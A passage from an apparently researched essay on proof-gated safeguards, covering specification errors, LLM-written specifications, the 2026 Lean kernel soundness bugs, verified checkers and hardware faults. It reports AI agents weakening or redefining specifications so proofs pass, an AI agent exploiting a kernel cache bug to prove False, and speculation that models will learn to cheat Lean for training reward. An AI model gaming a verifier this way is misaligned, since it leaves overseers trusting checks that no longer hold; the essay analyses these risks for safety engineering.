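Under this rule, key C opens the valve by itself. If the programmer implements the rule faithfully, the proof that the code meets it will succeed. The theorem above can also be proved. It is an AWS-style check that the new rule agrees with the old one whenever C is absent, but the mistake appears only when C is present, and the old version has no behaviour to compare against in that case.

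The per-update error of a proof-gated safeguard depends heavily on how often people change the specification. An update that makes the code faster doesn't change it, but one that responds to a new threat or adds a key usually does. Over thousands of years, a safeguard can't avoid updates of the second kind.

### Checking the specification itself

Engineers can catch the mistake in the three-key rule by trying to prove something that ought to follow from it:

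```lean
theorem needs_two_keys :
    ∀ a b c : Bool, rule3 a b c = true →
      2 ≤ a.toNat + b.toNat + c.toNat := by
  decide
```

Lean rejects this, because C alone is a counterexample. The method is powerful when someone thinks of the right consequence, and the engineers can then require the same theorem of every later version. But it checks only the consequences people have thought of. The researchers who verified the WPA2 handshake could have proved many consequences about secrecy without considering how often a phone installs its key.

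Examples can expose problems that nobody has put into words. Three keys have only eight combinations, and an operator who looked through all eight answers would notice that C opens the valve by itself. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem limits what xv6 may print on the screen but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that did nothing would satisfy it. They therefore checked the theorem with a simple example, in which they ran the system, typed a command and saw the expected output.

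Engineers can also check whether the specification rejects programs they know to be faulty. A specification that accepts a faulty program is too weak, and one that rejects a correct program is too strict or wrong. The valve's engineers could test theirs against code that opens the valve for one key, code that never opens it and code that ignores key B.

Comparing a specification with a second one, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, can reveal errors in either. If another engineer had described the three-key rule as "at least two keys are present", a checker would have found that the two versions disagree in one of the eight cases. AWS used its old engine in much the same way when it compared the two engines on live requests. But two people may misread the same ambiguous instructions in the same way, so multiplying their error rates as though they were independent can underestimate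 the chance that both specifications are wrong.

All these checks take less time if there is less to read. The full development for xv6 is about 1.6 million lines long. Most of its specifications need no separate trust, because the proof of the main theorem fails if one of them is wrong in a way that matters. People have to read only the main theorem and the definitions it uses. About 1,600 lines describe the behaviour the theorem allows, another 3,000 describe the machine and its devices, and more than 21,000 come from a standard model of the processor. Together, these are still several times longer than the kernel.

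Rute's remedy for misleading definitions resembles the careful procedure in Lean's manual. Someone writes the theorem separately, and a trusted tool checks that the submission proves exactly that theorem using only approved axioms. Redefining "+" in the submission would no longer work, because the tool would detect that the two theorems differ. This protects a good reference theorem from tampering, but if the reference contains the hasty three-key rule, the tool will accept a proof of that rule.

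### Specifications written by AI

If AI systems write the updates, people will be tempted to let them write the specifications as well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on programs that might be wrong. They gave three language models 1,403 short C programs from programming contests, with a description of what each program should do, and asked them to write specifications that an automatic verifier could check the programs against. Of these programs, 903 were incorrect, and the models weren't told which.

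If a specification is faithful, an incorrect program should fail verification. Each model wrote a valid and faithful specification for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. The more dangerous result, an incorrect program passing verification, was less common, at 9% of incorrect programs with the worst model and 4% with the best, GPT-5.5. Some of the specifications that let these programs pass were too weak to exclude the bug. More often, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification, as in 82% of GPT-5.5's false passes.

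That confirms what De Millo and colleagues feared about specifications and programs that aren't derived independently. Hiding the code from the specification's author should help, but it makes verification succeed less often. On correct programs, verification succeeded for 18% of specifications when the models saw both the description and the code, and for only 9% when they saw the description and the function's outline. An automatic verifier needs details such as loop invariants, which are hard to guess without the code. An author who hasn't seen the code could state what the program must achieve, and another could add the loop invariants. The verifier checks those too, so they can't weaken the requirement.

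When the models could revise their work using repeated feedback from the verifier and a second model acting as judge, the share of incorrect programs that got a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after its first revision and then got worse, possibly because it kept adjusting the specification towards the faulty code.

These figures probably understate what AI can do. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, and their method couldn't classify 42% of GPT-5.5's valid specifications, some of which may have been right. Many other AI errors only waste time. For example, a proof that fails because the verifier lacks a hint to guide it can't let a bad update through. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) counted 1,652 verification errors across three models, and 46% of them needed only small corrections to such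 hints.

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) describes how a specification in TLA+, a language for modelling systems such as databases, can have perfect syntax and still describe the wrong system, for example because a condition is too weak. Agents may also weaken a specification while looking for a proof. Early in the xv6 project, when each function's specification and proof shared a file, agents sometimes changed the specification to make the proof easier, or redefined its terms until it required nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved the specifications into separate files and told the agents which files they could edit. A plant could go further and prevent the agents from changing the valve's specification.

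### The data that are missing

The audits support the optimists on code. When engineers prove that a piece of code has a property, faults that violate that property nearly disappear from it, and the engineers can extend the proofs to cover more of the system. There is much less evidence about specifications, because nobody has measured how often changing a specification introduces a mistake.

A useful record would list every update to several long-lived verified systems and note whether it changed the code, the specification or an unproved part. For each fault found later, the record would give its location and the dates when it entered the system and was discovered. If errors shrink with effort, the number of faults per specification change should fall as a project gets older, but if they persist, that number should stay about the same, however many theorems the project has proved. The public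 history of seL4 and the records of iFACTS would be good places to start.

Even a perfect record couldn't directly confirm the valve's target. After n independent trials without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that the per-update error is below 2 × 10⁻⁶, engineers would need 1.5 million updates without a fault, from projects similar enough to pool.

Researchers could measure how well the checks work more quickly by planting mistakes on purpose. Suppose one update in 100 contains a wrong change to the specification. To bring the per-update error down to 2 × 10⁻⁶, the reviews, expected theorems and second specifications would together have to catch 99.98% of those mistakes. Demonstrating that would require planting about 15,000 realistic errors and having the checks catch every one. If researchers planted only 300 and the checks caught them all,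 they could conclude only that the checks miss fewer than 1%. The per-update error could then be as high as 10⁻⁴, and the valve's chance of failure over 10,000 years as high as 39%. The result would also depend on whether the planted mistakes resembled the ones people really make. An omission like the one in WPA2 is hard to plant because the person planting it has to think of it first.

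## Bugs in proof checkers

A soundness bug in the proof checker could let through any error, while a weak specification lets through only the errors it fails to forbid. People who look for soundness bugs try to prove False, the statement that is never true, because every other statement follows from it, including the claim that the mistyped valve code is safe.

In 2009, Rushby ranked bugs in proof checkers a distant third among the hazards he listed, because he knew of no false result that had reached wider use. Optimists expect a small checker, or several used together, to maintain that record over thousands of updates. In 2026, people began using AI systems to search checkers for bugs, which is a much harder test than honest use.

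### What the searches found

In March 2026, a search using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. It also produced two in nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, and one in lean4lean, a checker written in Lean. It produced none in Lean's official kernel. The searchers had more expert help with some checkers than with others, so the counts are a poor guide to which checker is safest.

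The clean result for the official kernel fitted Lean's early history. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than Coq's, partly because of periodic reports of soundness bugs in Coq, and that nobody had reported such a bug in the Lean 3 kernel.

In July 2026, people began to report soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel in quick succession. On the 22nd, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found using the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean can run programs while it reads a file, which lets users extend the language, so a file submitted as a proof can also contain an attack. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit Hulin's bug, and there were already cruder ways for such a program to get a false proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, Lean's recommended tool for untrusted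 proofs, which checks them separately from the submitted code.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's disproof was wrong, but Lean's official kernel and nanoda both accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

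In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped a check on nested data types, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list. nanoda made that check, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and failed to check a name elsewhere. That old copy happened to accept the part of the proof that the official kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a corrected version was available. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

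Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. Lean 4.33.0 followed on 10 August and Lean 4.33.1 on 21 August. Within a month, the developers had dealt with nine faults that could lead the official kernel to accept a false proof.

| Part that failed | Fixed | What other checkers did |
|---|---|---|
| A check for undefined variables | 22 July | Comparator was unaffected, because it works in a separate process |
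| Rules for nested data types | 28 July | nanoda did not have this bug, but an old version had another; lean4lean had the same bug |
| Recognising which types contain statements | 10 August | nanoda caught it |
| The module system | 10 August | nanoda caught it |
| Names that the kernel creates for its own use | 10 August | nanoda caught it |
| The test that separates statements from data | 21 August | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably doesn't have the bug |
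| A cache of earlier comparisons | 21 August | nanoda caught both false proofs |
| Memory management in Lean's runtime | 21 August | nanoda was unaffected |
| GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers | 21 August | Checkers that don't use GMP would catch a wrong result |

The cache bug came from a reasonable shortcut. To save time, the kernel stored which expressions it had found equal. If the first matched the second and the second matched the third, it treated the first and third as equal too. But the kernel's equality test is incomplete, meaning that it sometimes fails to detect that two expressions are equal. Its result for the first and third could therefore depend on what it had compared before. An AI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of False.

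Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, added more defensive checks. For example, the kernel now rechecks the rules it generates for each data type, which it used to install unchecked. Faults also kept appearing outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The cause was a function for cutting up strings, which is outside the kernel, as was the memory overflow that the lean-zip audit exposed.

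A search of Lean's kernel in March found no bugs, but four months later people with stronger models were finding bugs in it every few days. Unless all these bugs were introduced after March, the earlier result depended as much on the searcher's ability as on the kernel's soundness. In that case, a plant that chose the kernel that spring because of its record would have had an undetected error in its trusted base.

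### Whether two checkers fail independently

De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because it took two distinct bugs to get the Collatz proof past both checkers. The record of that summer provides a rough test of how independent they are. For seven of the nine faults, Lean's developers reported whether nanoda had the same one. These were the three kernel faults fixed on 10 August, the memory fault, and the faults involving nested data types, the test that separates statements from data, and the cache. nanoda shared one of the seven, the fault in the test for statements.

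Sharing one bug in seven makes it much more likely that both checkers fail together than if their failures were independent. Suppose the official kernel and nanoda each have a 10⁻³ chance of wrongly accepting a particular false proof. If they failed independently, both would accept it with probability 10⁻⁶. If nanoda shares one in seven of the official kernel's bugs, the probability is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 140 times higher. With only seven cases, the shared fraction is uncertain, and its usual 95% range runs from under 1% to nearly 60%.

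lean4lean did no better overall but failed in a different place. It had the bug in nested data types, because its author had ported that part from the official kernel, and it probably doesn't have the bug that nanoda shared. So for each of the seven faults, at least one of the three checkers, in its current version, would have rejected a proof that used that fault alone.

Kumar's proof used more than one fault, however. To get a false proof past several checkers, someone needs one usable bug in each, and the bugs can be unrelated. If each checker has a chance b of containing a bug that the search can find, the probability that k independent checkers all have one is bᵏ. For three checkers, this is 0.1% if b = 0.1, but still 12.5% if b = 0.5. For the official kernel in the summer of 2026, b was effectively 1.

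Old versions make this worse, because a searcher can use each published fix to find where the earlier version is weak. De Moura warns that people who rely on two checkers need current versions of both. That conflicts with the earlier advice to replace the valve's trusted base as rarely as possible. A plant that installs every patch changes its base several times in a bad month, but if it installs none, it relies on a checker with publicly known faults. Patches that only add checks are easier to accept, because at worst they make the checker reject a valid proof.

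Adding checkers doesn't always add independence either. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public collection of tests for Lean checkers. Its *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental program that someone adapted from nanoda to skip some comparisons and run faster. Using it beside nanoda would mostly repeat nanoda's mistakes. The Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a better candidate, a Rust checker written from scratch. It rejected 95 of 97 bad inputs, accepted 147 of 150 good ones, and declined to judge the other five, so it gave no wrong verdicts.

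But many of these tests come from known bugs, including the one in the Collatz proof, so a new checker's author can prepare for them. The Arena also has about 30 tests with no agreed answer. Lean's logic has no complete written definition separate from what the official kernel accepts, so an author who is unsure about an odd case will be tempted to copy the official code's behaviour, including its mistakes.

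Proof size is another limit on checking. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. De Moura says that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest of these developments, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. The valve's proofs would be tiny, but the proofs for a safeguard that screens DNA might not be.

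### Honest mistakes and searches for any accepted proof

How much a soundness bug matters depends on how the proofs are produced. An engineer who writes a proof of something true will rarely run into one. Lean's developers say the cache, statement-test and memory bugs all needed deliberately constructed input to trigger them, and matter only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, allows a rough estimate of the risk that a proof accidentally depends on a soundness bug. Hales puts the library's size at nearly 300,000 theorems. A newer checker, con-leche, whose code comes with a proof of consistency, has rechecked the whole library and should have rejected any theorem that depended on such a bug. It rejected none, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 10⁻⁵ per theorem.

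If each valve update needs ten new theorems, the chance that any of their proofs depends on a bug is at most about 10⁻⁴. If one in 100 of those bad proofs hides a dangerous fault, the chance that a checker bug lets such a fault through is at most about 10⁻⁶ per update, or 0.5% over 5,000 updates. The true figure is probably much lower, since no one seems to have run into any of these bugs by accident. But the estimate covers only proofs by authors like Mathlib's, most of whom had good reason to believe their theorems before proving them.

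A checker bug is more likely to let a faulty update through when an AI system writes the proof and keeps trying until the checker accepts. The system will probably find a valid proof if the update is correct. A faulty update has no valid proof, so the checker will accept an attempt only if it triggers a bug, which can happen without the system intending to deceive. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a bug by luck. After 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 1%. If one update in 100 is faulty, the per-update error is then 10⁻⁴, and the valve has a 39% chance of failure over its life.

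With the same figures, limiting attempts to 100 per update lowers the per-update error to 10⁻⁶ and the total to 0.5%. This works only while attempts are close to random. Training rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a model that happens to exploit a bug even once during training becomes more likely to exploit it again, and may start doing so regularly.

AI-written proofs already arrive faster than people can inspect them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, discusses the 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers turned out to have a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code. The post argues that checking a proof in Lean gives important evidence that a paper is right, despite soundness bugs, but does not guarantee it. AI-generated code needs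 some tests first, and by mid-November nobody had run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between its two authors. Max has bet that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that is wrong in a way that takes experts at least 48 hours to find. The proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined and discussed it. The error can be either an exploited bug or a theorem statement that differs subtly from the intended one. Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living, has bet against this.

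Despite their bet, Max and Thomas both expect more soundness bugs and expect AI systems to exploit them. Max thinks models will learn to cheat Lean, as they have cheated in other settings, because it is such a convenient source of training reward. He wonders whether some of the bugs OpenAI reported were first found this way. Thomas thinks such cheating will be easy to expose once people look. When someone writes out the bad definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Comparator also passes the proof along as data, which experts can examine in a fresh copy of Lean without running any of the submitted code.

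Thomas's argument is persuasive for a famous conjecture, since many people would inspect a surprising result, but nobody would inspect a routine update to a valve. The plant would have to build those inspections into the gate, which would run each definition through Lean's ordinary front end as well as its kernel and reject any that behaves differently in the two.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

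A checker is a program, so engineers can verify it too. Their proof should show that the checker accepts only what its logic allows. How much this protects the valve depends on whether the proof covers only the checker's source code or also the compiled code and the hardware that runs it.

Candle's correctness proof extends the furthest, down to the machine code that runs. Candle is a verified version of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small kernel, and is built on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Kumar and the other developers proved that every theorem Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. People still have to trust HOL4, the proof assistant the developers used to check this proof, and the formal model of the processor.

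Lean gained its first verified kernel, con-leche, in the autumn of 2026. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote con-leche and proved it consistent. The theorem is that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, there is a model in set theory in which all of them hold. A proof of False can't have such a model, so the theorem rules out programming mistakes that would let the kernel accept one. The verification does not slow checking, since con-leche checks Mathlib with about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

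If the valve's engineers had been using con-leche that summer, the theorem would have protected them from mistakes like those in nested data types, the cache and the test for statements. It would not have protected them from the memory fault or the arithmetic library fault, because con-leche runs on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, depends on a different compiler and runtime, so a false proof that con-leche accepts because of a fault in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to get through con-ron as well.

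The older project, lean4lean, aims to prove that a kernel closely modelled on the official one implements Lean's logic. Work on the proof had already exposed a different soundness bug, but when the Collatz proof appeared, the verification did not yet cover data types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura says finishing that part would have revealed it. In October he expected the whole verification to be complete within a few months.

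MetaRocq provides a checker for the core of Rocq's logic, with a proof in Rocq that the checker accepts exactly what the rules allow. Its developers had to assume that every computation in that logic finishes, and they left out some features, such as modules. *McTT* (2025) describes a verified kernel for a smaller type theory. The researchers were able to prove that every computation in this theory finishes and that the theory is consistent.

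| Checker | What the proof shows | Lowest layer it covers | What people still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | Every exported theorem is valid in higher-order logic | Machine code | HOL4, the processor model and the hardware |
| con-leche | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory | Lean code | Set theory, Lean's official kernel, compiler and runtime, and the hardware |
| con-ron | It follows con-leche's algorithm | Rust code | The translation from Rust to Lean, the Rust compiler, the hardware, and the assumptions of con-leche's proof |
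| lean4lean | It follows Lean's logic (unfinished in October 2026) | Lean code | Lean's official kernel, compiler and runtime, and the hardware |
| MetaRocq | It accepts exactly what the core rules allow | Rocq code | That computations finish, Rocq's kernel, the compiler and the hardware |

All the Lean checkers share the same logic. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that ordinary set theory can be translated into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and that a version of this type theory can be translated back if set theory is extended with certain very large infinite sets. An error in the formal definition of a model would undermine con-leche's theorem, and so would a contradiction in the extended set theory. More checkers for the same logic would not protect against such a contradiction. Mathematicians have used such theories for decades without finding one, which is much better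 evidence of consistency than any checker's record.

Trust in con-leche is also circular, because the official kernel checked its proof. An AI system wrote that proof, and this is when a bug in the official kernel would matter most. Other checkers can recheck it. The Arena includes con-leche's own Lean code among its tests, and kiota, which shares no code with the official kernel, accepted it. Rechecking reduces this circularity but can't remove it, since there are logical limits on how far any checker can verify itself.

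Lean's developers now use con-leche as a gate for changes to the official kernel. As Arthur Adjedj simplifies the kernel, Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its proof. If a change made the logic unsound, the repair should fail.

### How much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who helped to create the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the mistake was to make Lean's kernel so large. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) notes that set theory and simple type theory begin with a few basic principles, from which data types, recursive functions and arithmetic can all be derived. The derivations are tedious, but they happen outside the kernel, so an error in them can't produce a contradiction. Lean builds data types into the kernel. For users whose main concern is soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or, best of all, Candle.

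The summer's bugs partly support his preference for a small kernel. Of the nine faults, two involved nested data types and one was in the library for large numbers, and a small kernel needs neither. It would still run on a compiler and memory manager, so the memory fault could affect it. Candle's proof also addresses this risk.

Paulson also objects to storing proofs. Lean writes each proof out in full as an object that other programs can check. In *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson calls these objects unnecessary because Robin Milner designed a system, LCF, that works without them. In LCF, "theorem" is a protected type in the programming language, and only the kernel's rules can create a value of that type. Any theorem a program holds must therefore have been derived by valid steps, so the steps don't need to be recorded. Lean's proof objects take up a great deal of memory, and Paulson wrote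 on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed.

De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, in effect replies to Paulson. The nanoda checker had caught every bug that Selsam had found by then. Paulson's point still holds in a narrower form, because people found those bugs by searching the official kernel and then tried them on nanoda. There still seems to be no case where a disagreement between checkers was the first sign of a bug.

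Some people had suggested restricting the programs that Lean files can run, since the Collatz proof needed such a program to reach the bug. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could alter files or memory directly, and the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from. He also defends separating the kernel from the attacker's code, which stored proofs allow because a kernel in its own process can check them without running anything the attacker wrote. In Milner's design, the attacker's code and the kernel usually share a process, so safety depends on the programming language keeping them apart.

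Stored proofs have another advantage for a valve that has to last for millennia. If someone finds a soundness bug in the year 2400, the engineers can run every old proof through the corrected checker and learn which past updates depended on the bug. With Milner's design, they would need the original proof scripts and a system that could still run them.

The two camps are moving closer together. Lean's developers are simplifying the kernel, and they have a tool that translates data types into simpler forms so that a checker for a smaller logic could handle them. This provides much of what Paulson asks for while keeping the proof objects.

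### What would settle the question

A better record of searches for bugs would help most. People seldom say how hard they looked for the bugs they publish, or report searches that found nothing. If successively stronger models searched the same kernel with the same effort and found fewer bugs each time, that would be good evidence that the kernel's standing error was shrinking. One search that finds nothing is weak evidence, as the four months after March showed.

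Researchers could also measure the danger from optimising systems directly, by giving an AI system thousands of false theorems, rewarding it whenever the checkers accept a proof, and counting its successes. False theorems are much easier to produce in bulk than realistic mistakes in specifications, since a program can make them by altering true ones. As in the test with planted mistakes, showing that the valve meets its target would take about 15,000 false theorems with no accepted proofs, each with as many attempts as a real update gets. The result would hold only for AI systems no stronger than the one tested, and the valve will face stronger ones.

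Counting shared bugs is less promising. To show that two checkers share fewer than 1% of their bugs, researchers would need to find about 300 bugs in one checker and confirm that the other has none of them. Nobody has found that many soundness bugs in one checker, and a checker with that many would be too unreliable to use.

A verified checker avoids the problem of stronger searchers, because its theorem holds for every input, whatever produced it. The most informative experiment would therefore be a long, well-funded search for a proof of False that both con-leche and con-ron accept. If the search succeeded, either each program would have its own fault below the level its proof covers, as in the Collatz case, or the fault would be in something they share: the set theory, the statement of the consistency theorem, the kernel that checked the theorem's proof, or the processor.

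## Hardware faults and assumptions about the environment

If two verified checkers accept the same false proof, the processor that ran them could be the cause. Every proof about the valve also assumes that the processor, the key switches and the plant behave as formally described. When a part misfires or breaks at random, a second copy will probably still work. But if the description is wrong, every copy built to it has the same fault.

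### Bit flips and silent data corruption

A high-energy particle that strikes a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which is called a bit flip or single-event upset. It does no lasting damage to the chip, but one flip could open the valve. With one key present, the count of keys is 1, or 01 in binary. If the first digit flips, the count becomes 11, or 3, and the code opens the valve because it requires a count of at least 2. The theorem about the code is still true, because it describes a machine in which only the code changes stored numbers.

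Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and correct a flipped bit. Daniels (2026) points out in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that this memory doesn't protect the registers and caches inside the processor, where the count would be while the code used it.

Silent data corruption is any wrong result that a computer produces without signalling an error. It can result from a single bit flip or occur repeatedly on a defective processor. In 2021, engineers at Google reported finding a few defective processor cores per several thousand machines, and engineers at Meta reported finding hundreds of defective processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. One of Meta's defective processors calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, and files went missing because a program took their size to be zero.

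Google's engineers also described a core that encrypted data wrongly and made the matching mistake when decrypting it. Every test on that core passed, but no other machine could read the data. A plant that checks its valve processor's results only on that same processor could miss such a defect.

Later figures are no lower. Alibaba's engineers found about 3.6 defective processors per 10,000 in 2023, and in 2025 Meta's engineers gave a rate of about one fault per thousand devices for modern AI hardware. The companies tested different chips in different ways, so these numbers don't establish a trend. They also measure how many devices are defective, not how often a device gives a wrong answer. A defective core may fail on only one instruction, with certain numbers or at certain temperatures, and the valve's code may never trigger the fault.

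### Three copies and a vote

The standard protection is to run the code on three processors and have a simple circuit, the voter, pass on whichever answer at least two of them give. Let p be the probability that one processor wrongly answers "open" when someone tries a single key, and assume that the three fail independently. A particular pair is wrong, and the third processor right, with probability p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and all three processors are wrong with probability p³, so

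P(wrong vote) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If p = 10⁻⁶, the vote is wrong with probability 3 × 10⁻¹², an improvement of more than 300,000 times.

Now let a fraction c of each processor's faults come from causes that affect all three together, such as a power surge or a design defect. The total becomes roughly

cp + 3p²

With c = 1%, the first term is 10⁻⁸ and the second is too small to matter. Voting then improves on a single processor only a hundredfold, and extra copies don't help.

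| Processors | All faults independent | 1% of faults shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

To get most of the benefit of three processors, engineers would have to keep the shared fraction below about 3p, or three faults in a million. IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, suggests fractions between 0.5% and 5% for programmable electronics and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, so 1% is a reasonable guess and three in a million is far too low.

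If the chance of a hardware fault opening the valve is 10⁻⁸ per attempt, and someone tries it with a single key 200 times in 10,000 years, the chance that a fault ever opens it is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. That is far below the 1% the valve's owners can accept, but the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. They are not independent if there is a standing error, such as a design defect in all three processors.

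Voting also depends on repairing failed processors. Suppose each processor fails at a constant rate, once in 20 years on average. Without repair, the first of three fails after about 6.7 years on average and the second about 10 years later, so the valve loses its majority after about 16.7 years, sooner than a single processor would be expected to fail. If engineers replace a failed processor within a week, two are out of action together only about once in 3,500 years. If replacement takes a month, this happens about once in 800 years. Engineers also have to know that a processor has failed, and on a valve opened only twice a decade, the voter will rarely detect a disagreement unless someone runs regular tests.

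John von Neumann worked out in the 1950s how far this approach can go. His scheme replaces each wire in a circuit with a bundle of n wires that carry the same signal, and repeatedly restores the majority value before errors can build up. If each component's error rate is below a certain threshold, the chance that a bundle goes wrong at any one step falls exponentially with n. For illustration, let it be 10^(−n/10). A computation of N steps then fails with probability at most N × 10^(−n/10), and keeping that below δ requires

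n = 10 log₁₀(N/δ)

For a trillion steps and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, n is 180, and it rises to 210 for a computation a thousand times longer. The redundancy grows only with the logarithm of the length, so running for millennia is not in itself an obstacle. Finnveden and colleagues rely on this kind of error correction to argue that institutions could remain stable for millions of years.

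The result holds only if components fail independently. The scheme also can't make the answer more reliable than the last component that acts on it. If the relay for the valve's only motor sticks in the "open" position, the valve will open no matter how many processors voted to keep it shut.

### The Airbus recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigators, describes a drop lasting four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected the path. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to a copy of the US investigators' account on NTSB Reports (2025).

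Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The affected computer, the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes Airbus's notice to airlines, which attributed the weakness to the combination of one type of ELAC hardware and software version L104.

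EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), from the European aviation regulator, followed the same day. It warned that in the worst case the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to replace L104 with version L103+ before the next flight, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December 2025 Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the equivalent US rule, estimates that the work takes three hours per aircraft. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) has since allowed other approved units but kept the ban on L104.

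Nobody has confirmed the full cause. In its preliminary assessment, Airbus called the ELAC malfunction a possible contributing factor. Daniels, writing in May 2026, guessed that L104 added a function whose results the other channels didn't cross-check, and that the software didn't keep spare copies of critical data.

Both versions were exposed to the same particles. If Airbus's explanation is right, an update removed some of the software's tolerance for them, so a random fault that might have been harmless in one computer became a weakness of every aircraft running L104. That is a per-update error in the strict sense. A conventional proof might have missed it, because L104 could have been proved correct on the assumption that memory keeps whatever the program writes.

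Engineers can put the faults into the proof instead. Daniels describes how the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380 kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted, so that it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. A simplified version for the valve stores a yes-or-no value three times and takes a vote:

```lean
def vote (a b c : Bool) : Bool := (a && b) || (a && c) || (b && c)

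theorem one_bad_copy :
    ∀ x y : Bool, vote x x y = x ∧ vote x y x = x ∧ vote y x x = x := by
  decide
```

Here x is the true value and y is whatever the damaged copy contains. The theorem is that the vote returns x whichever copy is damaged. An update that dropped a copy would no longer satisfy the theorem, so the gate would reject it. The proof still assumes that at most one copy is wrong at a time, but this assumption about the environment is much weaker than assuming that memory never fails.

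The recall is also a good example of reversing an update, because the old version still existed, mechanics could load it within hours, and regulators could order them to do so. But the problem was discovered only after an accident caused 22 injuries.

### Ariane 5 and the assumption in reused code

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It carried two identical guidance units running software that had worked well on Ariane 4. No one had formally proved that software correct, but people trusted it because it had flown successfully for years.

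The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path the number never came close to that limit, so the engineers had left the conversion unprotected to save processing time. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times faster. The number overflowed, and the active unit shut down. The backup couldn't take over because it had failed a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

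A formal proof would have had the same weakness if its authors had taken over Ariane 4's assumption. The theorem would have been

if −32,768 ≤ x ≤ 32,767, the conversion doesn't overflow

which is true for both rockets. On Ariane 5 it was useless, because x went outside the range. A proof gate can help here only if someone has to establish the condition again for each new vehicle.

The official inquiry traced the shutdown to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching off a failed unit and relying on its twin is right when the failure is random, but disastrous when both units share a false assumption.

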